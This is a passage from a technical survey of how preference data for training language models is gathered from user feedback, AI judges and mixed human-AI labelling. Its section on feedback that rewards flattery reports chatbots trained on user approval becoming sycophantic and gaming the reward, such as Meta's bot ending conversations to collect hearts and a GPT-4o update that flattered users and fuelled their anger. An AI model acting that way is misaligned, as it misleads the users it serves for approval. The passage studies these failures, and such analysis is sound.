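The fullest public attempt to build preference pairs from users' next messages is *WildFeedback*, a Microsoft dataset by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024). They started with the 148,715 WildChat conversations that had more than one exchange and used GPT-4o to look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks and praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as requests for revision and factual corrections. GPT-4o found at least one sign of dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and at least one sign of satisfaction in 5,447.

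GPT-4o then summarised what the user wanted. In the water example, the summary might be "The user wants a one-word answer." In one version of the dataset, the rejected answer was the saved reply that drew the complaint, and GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer with the summary in its instructions. This gave 20,281 pairs. In the on-policy version, the model in training wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. Some users want harmful things, so the researchers also told the models to make the chosen answer safe.

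Shi and colleagues checked several of these steps. GPT-4o's agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.50 for dissatisfaction, the signal used to create the pairs. The experts agreed with one another about as much. In a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-4o's chosen reply fitted the user's preferences better than the rejected one over 70% of the time. For the smaller models, the figure was about 50%. The researchers therefore discarded on-policy pairs that failed this test, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 for each model.

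That check also gave a reason to use real feedback. Without the summary of the user's wishes, GPT-4o often preferred the reply that ignored them, so a judge model working from the prompt alone would have reversed some of these labels.

The researchers trained three small models separately on WildFeedback and on 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset judged by GPT-4. Phi 3's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 24.3% to 34.9% with WildFeedback and to 32.5% with UltraFeedback. Shi and colleagues describe WildFeedback as consistently better, but Qwen 2, for example, reached 39.4% with GPT-4o's WildFeedback answers and 40.6% with the UltraFeedback equivalent. On 540 test prompts from WildFeedback itself, Llama 3 trained on users' feedback beat its UltraFeedback counterpart 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. The researchers used GPT-4o in the summaries, the answers and the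 judging, so the later steps might not catch a misreading of users at the first step.

### How much the complaint adds

A pair built this way reflects both the user's complaint and the skill of the model that writes the better answer. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to prompts that had drawn complaints, both with and without showing it the complaint, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the results. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the fine-tuned models' scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has short questions. It lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they offer is that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely.

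Jin and colleagues got a more favourable result with a different design. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its own answers, without help from a stronger model, and trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites. On a test that imitates the tastes of individual WildChat users, the model beat ChatGPT's original answers in 52.0% of comparisons when its rewrites had drawn on users' complaints, and in 46.3% when it had rewritten without them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the two versions scored almost the same, at 35.2% and 34.7%. This suggests that complaints help more with learning what particular people like than with improving general quality.

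Jin and colleagues had to filter the data heavily, using a reward model to discard poor examples, including rewrites that scored below the original. The gain on the test of individual tastes was over 20 points with the filter and 2.5 without it. Much of the labelling therefore depended on a reward model's scores as well as the user's judgement.

Finding the complaints is difficult. In Jin and colleagues' analysis, GPT-4o classified 26.5% of WildChat's user messages as new attempts with feedback and 1.25% as praise. Shi and colleagues used stricter criteria and found a signal in only 12.8% of the multi-turn conversations. But when Liu and colleagues annotated 34 WildChat conversations by hand, they found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. GPT-4o-mini, their automatic detector, found 36% of the feedback that people had marked in their two collections.

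Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid classifying messages or writing new answers. They run the model over the saved reply twice, once normally and once with the user's next message in view, and give each token a score:

score = log p(token | conversation, next message) − log p(token | conversation)

Suppose the model normally gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 when the complaint is in its context. The comma's score is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so training makes the comma less likely. The probability of "YES" might rise from 0.90 to 0.95, a score of +0.05, so training hardly changes it. If the next message is unrelated (one user followed a request for an email with "What is 27\*4?"), including it barely changes the probabilities, and the model learns almost nothing from it.

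With this method, 14,000 WildFeedback conversations raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 49.3% to 51.9%. The same number of random WildChat conversations raised it to 50.7%, with a slight loss on mathematics and code. These gains are small, but they came from the same saved answers that had made Qwen3-4B much worse when used as demonstrations.

### Personal data and consent

WildChat's users opted in, and the researchers replaced each IP address with a scrambled code, called a hash. The hash stays the same across conversations, and the dataset also gives the user's country and state, so anyone can group conversations that probably came from one person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* does this to follow users over time. Jin and colleagues also had a language model write a profile of each user's preferences from their past conversations. The profiles cover things like tone and level of detail, but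 the same procedure would work for illnesses or debts.

The text is harder to make anonymous than the address. People paste in letters, CVs and messages from colleagues, and a user who agrees to share a conversation can't consent for everyone it mentions. Publication is also hard to reverse, because other people will have copies. The Vicuna Team released its model but had no plan to release the ShareGPT conversations. A company that trains on its own logs doesn't have to publish them, although its model may still repeat personal details from them, a risk that Liu and colleagues raise. The company also needs its users' permission, and people who use a product every day may think less about a clause in its terms than WildChat's volunteers thought about trading their transcripts for free access.

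### Feedback that rewards flattery

Companies have far more of this data than researchers do, and can test the results on live users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart reactions that people can leave on its chatbot's messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would receive one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave.

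They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight they put on this reward, alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each, a small weight produced 9.7% more hearts than none, and a larger weight produced 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The tone became more cheerful, and the chatbots asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbots learned to end conversations. One replied to a user's gibberish with several affectionate goodbyes. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% at first to 2.8% with the larger weight.

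The reward model was also poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes penalised correct refusals. Praise in the public data has a similar flaw. Liu and colleagues found that the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts that led to praise were of below-average quality, and that many came from people who congratulated a model for breaking its rules.

OpenAI had this problem on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

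OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response.

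OpenAI called this an early assessment and had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta's experiment is better evidence that rewarding user approval can distort behaviour, because Meta varied only the weight of that reward. According to OpenAI's account, a trial with users may also miss the problem, since it measures the same approval that the model was trained to get.

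A company that reuses saved conversations also cannot have one person write the prompt and another judge the answer, as a buyer of human labels can, because the user who clicks on a thumb or a heart is always the one who wrote the prompt.

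## The case for having cheaper models write and judge the answers

Having models produce the data gives a developer more control than reusing saved conversations, which are limited to what people happened to ask and how they reacted. The developer can choose the prompts and the model that answers them. For preference pairs, they can have a judge model pick the better answer, or build each pair so that they already know which answer should be better.

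### A teacher writes the answers

The best-known early example is *Alpaca*, a Stanford model whose training data cost $500 to generate. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. They put examples from this set into a prompt and had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, write new instructions in the same style and answer them. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the resulting 52,000 examples, which took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

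Five of the researchers compared Alpaca's answers with its teacher's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and the teacher won 89. The test was small and probably made Alpaca look better than it was, because people who compare answers quickly favor fluent writing over accuracy. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which hasn't been true since 1974.

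The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, published a much larger recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024). A model that gets the same request thousands of times tends to repeat itself, so the team varied the requests with about 250,000 short descriptions of people, such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks". If GPT-4o is given this description and told to create a coding problem, it might write one about deciding when to stop training a network. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes a Python program that solves the problem, and the two together form one demonstration. The team made about 35,000 programming demonstrations this way and about 220,000 in mathematics, where GPT-4o also wrote the solutions.

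The team took other prompts from public collections such as WildChat. It generally kept answers written by people or leading models and used GPT-4o to replace answers from weaker models. It also deleted answers that mentioned a model or its developer, because a model trained on them might identify itself as ChatGPT. The final set has 939,344 demonstrations.

To see what the generated data contributed, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model without the demonstrations based on descriptions of people. It scored 53.6 on IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs", compared with 72.8 for the model trained with them. Part of this large difference comes from practice for the test, because the team had generated prompts for the same 25 types of instruction that IFEval uses.

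Ai2's next recipe, *Olmo 3* (2025), checks more of the answers. For a programming problem like the one above, QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, writes up to 16 programs. GPT-4.1 writes tests for them, and only programs that pass stay in the data. Short scripts check whether answers follow instructions such as a required number of paragraphs. Ordinary chat answers can't be tested this way, so the team had DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model, answer the prompts and then removed answers with obvious faults, such as unfinished reasoning and excessive repetition. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 are Chinese models, and the team also removed answers whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. The team trained the reasoning version of the 7-billion-parameter model on about 2.3 million demonstrations.

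Lambert thinks model-generated data has largely replaced human-written data for demonstrations, because strong models now write better answers than most people can at the scale required, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Lambert considers the evidence for preference labels more mixed.

### A judge model labels the pairs

The first documented large-scale use of model-generated data in RLHF was Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. Its constitution is a list of principles written by people. A model applies these principles in two stages, first to produce demonstrations and then to produce preference pairs.

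In the critique stage, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle from the list, and rewrites it. It can repeat this several times with different principles. Suppose someone asks for the best way to ruin a person's reputation and the model suggests forging a document. Given a principle against helping people harm others, the model would point out the problem and write a new answer that declines to help. The developer keeps only the original prompt and the last rewrite as a demonstration.

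In the comparison stage, a judge model receives a prompt, two answers labelled A and B, and a principle. In early versions, the developer ended the judge's prompt with words like "The answer is:" and read the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Judge models now usually explain their reasoning before choosing. The developer then trains a reward model on these labels and continues with reinforcement learning as usual. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

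*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from its own reconstruction of the comparison stage, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the judge. In the conversation about ruining a reputation, the person now wants to call someone an offensive name in public. One answer recommends a tweet, and the other recommends making the claim more general. Both help with the insult, and there is little reason to prefer either, but the second counts as preferred because the judge gave it a 58% probability of being better, against 42% for the first.

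A reward model trained on a weak judge's labels can do worse than chance. Yang and colleagues tested one on 2,000 pairs about harmful requests that people had labelled, and it agreed with the people only 35.6% of the time. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, agreement was 45.7%, still below chance. Anthropic had already found that the method seemed to need a judge with well over 10 billion parameters and some worked examples in its prompt. Yang and colleagues gave their judges no examples in the main comparison, so their results probably understate what the method could do at the time.

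UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues released in 2023, uses a stronger judge and more varied answers. Its prompts go to a pool of models of different sizes and families, and four of the models answer each one. GPT-4 then rates the answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Here is how one record might look, with invented ratings:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
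|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 |

The usual way to get a preference pair from these ratings is to choose the answer with the highest mean, A, and reject one of the others at random.

Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot from Hugging Face, showed in late 2023 that such data was useful. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues trained it on demonstrations from a teacher model and then, with DPO, on UltraFeedback pairs. They bought no human labels, and Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. But GPT-4 grades MT-Bench and had also labelled the training pairs, so Zephyr had in effect been trained on the preferences of the model that graded it. Lambert credits UltraFeedback with starting the wide adoption of DPO.

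Tülu 3 follows the same steps with newer models, GPT-4o as the judge, and some answers from the model being trained. After DPO on about 271,000 of these pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model's average over twelve benchmarks rose from 60.6 to 64.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.4% to 33.5%, but its safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2. The number of different prompts mattered more than the number of pairs. Making extra pairs from the same 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, for a total of 383,000 pairs, gave about the same results as using one pair per prompt.

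Judge models can also score answers during reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3's training, Qwen3 32B gives each answer to an open-ended chat prompt a score between 0 and 1. Some developers first have a model write a separate rubric for each prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its strict rules include listing exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period, and its looser principles include writing clearly and leaving out needless detail. Such a rubric breaks much of the question "Is this a good answer?" into smaller questions that are easier to check, although someone still has to trust the model's choice of criteria.

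### Pairs that need no judge

Yang and colleagues avoid the near-tie in the insult example by adding a short description to two copies of the prompt, requesting a harmless response in one and a harmful response in the other. The same model answers both, and the answer to the "harmless" prompt automatically becomes the chosen one. For the insult, the "harmless" prompt produced a warning that the claim was probably false and could do serious damage, while the "harmful" prompt produced encouragement to go ahead despite having no justification. The two prompts should be nearly identical apart from the description, or the answers may also differ in ways the developer didn't intend.

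When LLaMA-7B generated the data, GPT-4 judged the model trained with contrasting prompts less harmful than one trained on the judge's labels in 84.8% of comparisons, and people also clearly preferred it. Yang and colleagues then kept their contrasting answers but had a judge model relabel them. Relabelling with the 7-billion-parameter model made the results much worse. Relabelling with the 30-billion-parameter model made little difference on harmlessness and improved the trained model's story outlines. So contrasting prompts are most useful when the available model can follow an instruction but can't reliably compare two answers. Today's judges are far better than LLaMA-30B, so the original reason for the method has weakened.

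Contrasting prompts are still useful for teaching one specific skill. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rewrote prompts to loosen one of their constraints. The answer to the looser prompt then served as the rejected answer to the original, like the goldfish poem that breaks the rule about the letter g. This produced nearly 20,000 pairs.

Another approach is to have two models of different sizes answer the same prompt and always choose the larger one's answer. Kim, Bae and colleagues did this in 2023 to train a model called ALMoST. They assumed that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt would usually write a better answer than a smaller model with fewer, and trained a reward model on the resulting rankings.

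The idea has since worked with weak models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) kept Tülu 3's prompts and starting model but replaced its pool of strong models and its judge. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote every chosen answer, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote every rejected one. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks, although neither Qwen model was better than the starting model.

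Geng and colleagues explain this with an experiment on formatting. A small Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But when they used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference and gone far beyond either example. This helps when the difference is better reasoning, but DPO can also amplify any accidental difference between the two answers.

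Olmo 3 uses this method at large scale. Qwen3 32B writes the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, writes the rejected one. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, fine-tuning on the larger model's answers alone lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The gains were mainly in mathematics, code and reasoning, but the IFEval score fell by about four points.

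Ai2 also found that UltraFeedback's method worked less well once every model in the pool was good. Using newer answer models and a newer judge did not improve on Ai2's older dataset, probably because the chosen and rejected answers had become too similar. The team therefore had a weak model answer every prompt, and rejected the worst answer instead of a random one. In the table above, this method would always pair A with D. The new pairs worked much better than the older data, and combining them with the Qwen pairs worked better than using either alone.

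The last method compares probabilities instead of writing new answers. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, take two models from the same family, one of them better aligned with human preferences, and score an answer by

r(answer) = log [p_strong(answer | prompt) / p_weak(answer | prompt)]

Suppose the strong model gives answer A a log-probability of −40 and the weak model gives it −52. A's score is the difference, 12. If answer B gets −35 and −41, its score is 6, so A becomes the chosen answer even though the strong model is more likely to write B. Subtracting the weak model's log-probability discounts whatever both models are likely to write, such as stock phrases, and leaves what alignment training has changed. DPO uses the same log-ratio as a score, but the two models here don't have to be the versions before and after a DPO run.

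Xu and colleagues tested 221 pairs of models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with verified labels. The labels were more accurate when the gap in alignment between the two models was wider. With almost no gap, accuracy was near 50%, which is chance. One pair of 7-billion-parameter Mistral models reached 77.2%, or 82.6% when the prompt included instructions suited to its topic. GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.2% as a judge. The stronger Mistral model scored only 50.0% when it judged the answers directly, so its probabilities contained information that was missing from its verdicts.

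The 82.6% version of Dr. SoW then labeled training data for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Training on these labels raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 40.7%. Labels from ArmoRM, a leading trained reward model, raised it to 55.2% but did less well than Dr. SoW's on Arena-Hard, a harder set of questions. When neither model in the Dr. SoW pair had earlier preference training, the adjusted win rate reached only 27.5% at best, so the method mostly reuses preferences already trained into the stronger model.

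### Cheap labels and repeatable experiments

The main argument for AI labels is their price, which Lambert puts at under a cent each. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts with four answers each, or just under a cent per rated answer. One human label per prompt would have cost at least $271,000 at Lambert's price of a dollar each. The $10,000 doesn't include generating the answers or the researchers' time, but a buyer of human labels has to pay for those too.

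Lambert notes that cheap labels from models opened this research to many people who could never have paid for human data. Using a model also avoids the long search for a vendor and the weeks of waiting for batches. If the model being trained changes, the developer can have a judge label its new answers straight away instead of working with outdated ones. If the developer decides that answers should be shorter, they can edit the judge's instructions and relabel the whole dataset, whereas human labelers would need new guidelines and more paid hours.

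Cheap labels also make controlled experiments practical. Tülu 3 had five judges label the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. It also tried more than a dozen mixtures of preference data before settling on one. Few teams could afford human labels for that many trials, and even then, a second group of annotators would have different habits from the first.

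In another experiment, the team took the prompts from three existing preference datasets, including the human-labelled HelpSteer2, and produced new answers and labels with its own method. Models trained on the new versions did better than models trained on the originals. But the new versions also had different answers, written by newer models, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o judged better than HelpSteer2's annotators. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels more directly and found that models trained on either kind were about equally good.

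Lambert, also the first author of *Tulu 3*, recommends that newcomers try AI labels first and expects larger operations to add human labels eventually. The price of human work stays roughly constant while judge models get better and cheaper, so the case for AI labels should get stronger, at least for tasks on which models are already reliable.

### Teachers and judges that anyone can run

Alpaca depended on a commercial model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, which was one reason Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research. OpenAI has since withdrawn text-davinci-003, so nobody can generate the same data again. A developer who downloads an open-weight model can keep using the same version for years, under the terms of its licence.

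Open models seem to judge answers about as well as GPT-4o. In the Tülu 3 comparison of judges, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3, compared with 57.2 for labels from the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and 56.6 for labels from the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B. Differences this small could easily be noise. The team still chose GPT-4o for the final dataset because it was easier to use and cost less per request than the largest Llama, which can be downloaded but needs a lot of expensive hardware to run.

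Open weights also make some methods possible that a text-only service rules out. Dr. SoW needs the probability of every token in an answer that another model may have written. So does on-policy distillation, a method that has become common in large training runs. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores each of its tokens:

score = log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student 0.5, the score is −2.3 and the token becomes less likely. A student that only imitates finished answers gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes, and in a long answer one odd token can lead to others. With on-policy distillation, the teacher's feedback covers the situations the student gets into.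 Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with forms of this method.

To imitate a teacher's reasoning, a developer has to be able to read it, and few models had fully visible reasoning when Ai2 built Olmo 3. That is why Ai2 used QwQ, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 so often in the recipe. But it used commercial models for many other jobs. GPT-4.1 wrote the code tests and judged some of the preference pairs, and GPT-5 demonstrated how to search the web.

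### Errors of position and length

Judge models make some mistakes often enough to distort a dataset, such as favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders. It picked the same answer both times in only 65% of cases, and most of its inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer that came first.

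The standard remedy for a judge's order bias is to ask twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, and 40% when it comes second. The average is 55%, so A is at most slightly better. The developer can use the average as the label or drop the pair because the verdict changed. Dropping such pairs gives cleaner labels but removes many of the close comparisons. Asking twice also doubles the cost, to perhaps two cents per pair.

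Randomising the order is cheaper. Yang and colleagues did this when people and GPT-4 compared their models' answers. Over many comparisons, a preference for the first answer then helps both models equally. Randomising doesn't correct individual verdicts, so it is better suited to comparing two models than to labelling training pairs.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair in the same order, because models generate text partly at random. Lambert mentions research in which sampling a judge repeatedly gave a better estimate of its real verdict. Voting among the verdicts can't correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, unless the votes come from several models that don't share it. Judges also tend to favour their own answers, which is a reason not to use the same model as both writer and judge.

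The preference for long answers is harder to remove because it doesn't only come from judges. *Olmo 3* reports that larger models write longer answers than smaller ones, so a pair labelled by model size has the same bias as one labelled by GPT. DPO can then exaggerate the difference, as it did with the bold headings. Longer answers can also inflate results. A model trained on labels from one version of Dr. SoW, which applied its safety instructions to every prompt, wrote answers about 50% longer than before and won 44.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, but only 30.0% after adjustment for length.

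Ai2 has tried two remedies. For Tülu 3, it changed the training method. Ordinary DPO adds up the change in log-probability over a whole answer, so a long answer can get a high score from a tiny change in each token. The length-normalised version divides the total by the number of tokens. In a trial on UltraFeedback, the starting model averaged 55.7, ordinary DPO gave 55.2, and the best length-normalised run gave 57.3. With other settings, the length-normalised version gave only 46.8, so it needs careful tuning.

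For the chat version of Olmo 3, Ai2 changed the data instead. It kept only pairs in the chat and multi-turn sets whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. This filter would remove a pair with a chosen answer of 420 tokens and a rejected one of 250, even if the longer answer was better. It made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its scores on mathematics tests, where working through more steps helps. The team almost always preferred the shorter answers when it tried the model out, and accepted the lower scores. After reinforcement learning, the model that had started with shorter answers performed better overall. Ai2 suspects that this was because the smaller model had a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer during that stage, and concise answers made better use of it.

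## The case for dividing the labelling between people and models

People and judge models make different mistakes, so a dataset that combines their labels can be more accurate than one from either source alone. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers. On 7,000 of them the better answer is fairly obvious, and the judge model is right 92% of the time while a hurried annotator is right 85%. On the other 3,000, the judge is right only 52% of the time and the annotator 75%. The judge alone would label 80% of the pairs correctly, and annotators alone 82%. If annotators labelled only the 3,000 harder pairs and the judge labelled the rest, accuracy would be about 87%, for roughly 30% of the cost of having people label every pair.

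The argument for dividing the labelling is that people are needed only where their judgement changes the result. But pairs don't arrive sorted into easy and hard, so a developer has to guess which ones need a person before paying anyone to look at them.

### HyPER

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, introduced HyPER, a method that learns to make this guess. They first built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by both crowdworkers and GPT-4. They could then assemble any mix of human and model labels by choosing which label to use for each pair.

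Miranda's *Hybrid preferences* (2024), a post for Ai2, explains the steps. The researchers trained reward models on different mixes and recorded each one's score on RewardBench. They described a mix by counting the human-labelled pairs in it that had certain features, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers. Then they fitted a quadratic regression, which predicts the score from the counts. With only one feature it would look like this:

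predicted score = a + b × n + c × n²

Here n is the number of pairs with that feature that people label. The squared term lets the benefit shrink or reverse as n grows. With invented values of a = 70, b = 0.004 and c = −0.0000005, the predicted score rises from 70 to 73.5 when people label 1,000 such pairs and to 78 when they label 4,000, but it is back to 70 when they label 8,000.

To divide a dataset, the developer generates many possible splits between people and the judge, predicts the score for each, and picks the one with the best predicted score. This takes little compute because the developer doesn't have to train a reward model for each split.

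Reward models trained on HyPER's mixes of human and AI labels scored 7 to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on either kind alone. On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels outperformed the fully human-labelled version. Results were similar on other datasets, including HelpSteer2.

Human labels helped most on pairs whose prompts were moderately complex, measured by things like the number of requirements, or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple pairs don't need a human label, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model. If that's right, the rule "send the hard cases to people" is slightly wrong, because a crowdworker with four minutes may do no better than GPT-4 on a prompt with a dozen requirements.

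### Looking for the judge's mistakes

HyPER works with general features of pairs. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, try to find the particular pairs that a judge has labelled wrongly. GPT-4o labels everything, and the developer trains a reward model on its labels. The reward model then scores the same pairs:

margin = r(answer GPT-4o chose) − r(answer GPT-4o rejected)

The reward model learns the pattern most labels follow, so a label that breaks the pattern gets a small or negative margin. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers accurate summaries but once chose a summary with a wrong date. The reward model might score that summary 1.2 and the rejected one 2.0, a margin of −0.8. People label the low-margin pairs, except those with the very lowest margins, where errors are so likely that the method reverses the labels automatically. The developer then trains a new reward model on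 the corrected labels and the high-margin pairs, and repeats the process.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, by revealing its existing labels a few at a time. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the pairs, the reward model reached 89.6%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs made little difference.

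This method can miss systematic errors in GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o consistently favours longer answers, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the wrong labels will have large margins, so people will check very few of them. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of high-margin pairs, under 0.1% of the data, which should catch a judge that has badly misunderstood the task but could easily miss a moderate bias.

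Human labels can also improve the judge's work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) find human-labelled pairs similar to the one being judged and put them in the judge's prompt as examples. Their procedure selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. In a smaller test, filtering new data with judges alone raised a reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while filtering it with people raised the score by 2.3. Giving the judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points compared with judging without them.

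The people in that project could use search engines, have a model run code, and consult chatbots, as long as they made the final decision themselves. In a separate comparison, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had a model's notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they had the full set of tools. So part of the benefit came from dividing the work within each label, with models gathering the evidence and a person weighing it.

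### Measuring and subtracting a bias

A small number of human labels can also be used to estimate how far a judge is off on average, and correct for it. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On a random sample of 1,000 pairs that people also label, the judge picks the longer answer 71% of the time and people pick it 58% of the time. The judge's bias is about 13 points, so we can estimate that people would pick the longer answer in 70 − 13 = 57% of the whole dataset.

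Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to DPO. A judge labels a large set of N pairs, people label a smaller set of n, and the judge labels the smaller set too. The corrected training loss is

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(pair, AI label) − (1/n) Σ w × [ℓ(pair, AI label) − ℓ(pair, human label)]

The first sum runs over the N pairs and the second over the n pairs. ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair. If the judge and the person agree, the bracket is zero and the pair adds nothing to the second sum. If they disagree, the second sum removes some of the pressure from the judge's labels and adds pressure toward the response the person preferred.

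The weight w is needed when different models wrote the answers in the two sets, as when a developer borrows an older human-labelled dataset:

w = [p_AI(A) × p_AI(B)] / [p_H(A) × p_H(B)]

Here p_AI(A) is the probability that the model behind the large set would write answer A, and p_H(A) is the same probability for the model behind the human-labelled set. Pairs that resemble the large set get more weight. If the same model wrote both sets, w is 1.

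The correction works best when the judge is fairly good. In the example above, 1,000 human labels alone would give an estimate of people's preference for longer answers with a standard error of 1.6 points. If the judge disagrees with people on 15% of pairs, combining the two sources cuts the error to about 1.2 points. If it disagrees on 30%, combining them raises the error to about 1.7, and the developer would do better to use the human labels alone.

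Xia and colleagues tested the method with deliberately biased judges and took 20% of the labels from a reliable source. For summaries, the judge favoured length. Models trained with DPO beat reference summaries 71.8% of the time with the uncorrected mixture of labels, 74.6% with the correction, and 81.6% with reliable labels throughout. In dialogue the figures were 57.0%, 59.7% and 64.5%. The correction closed roughly a third of the gap between the uncorrected mixture and fully reliable labels. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the reliable labels for both tasks in place of people, and it also judged these comparisons. When GPT-6 Luna judged them instead, the correction gained 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 points on dialogue, but the dialogue gain was within the margin of error.

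This approach needs a different sample of human labels from the one *RLTHF* collects. *RLTHF* has people label the pairs that the judge probably got wrong, so the judge's error rate on those pairs is a poor estimate of its overall error rate. A developer who wants to use both methods also has to pay for labels on some randomly chosen pairs.

### A small model that labels the rest

The judge doesn't have to be a large commercial model. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a very small model, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, on 30% of a human-labelled dataset. It learns to score answers as a reward model does and then labels the other 70%. A larger model trains on those labels, with each pair weighted by the small model's confidence:

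C = 2 × [σ(score of chosen − score of rejected) − 0.5]

σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. If the small model scores the chosen answer 3 points higher, σ is 0.95 and the pair gets a weight of about 0.9. If the lead is only 0.2, the weight is 0.1 and the pair hardly affects training.

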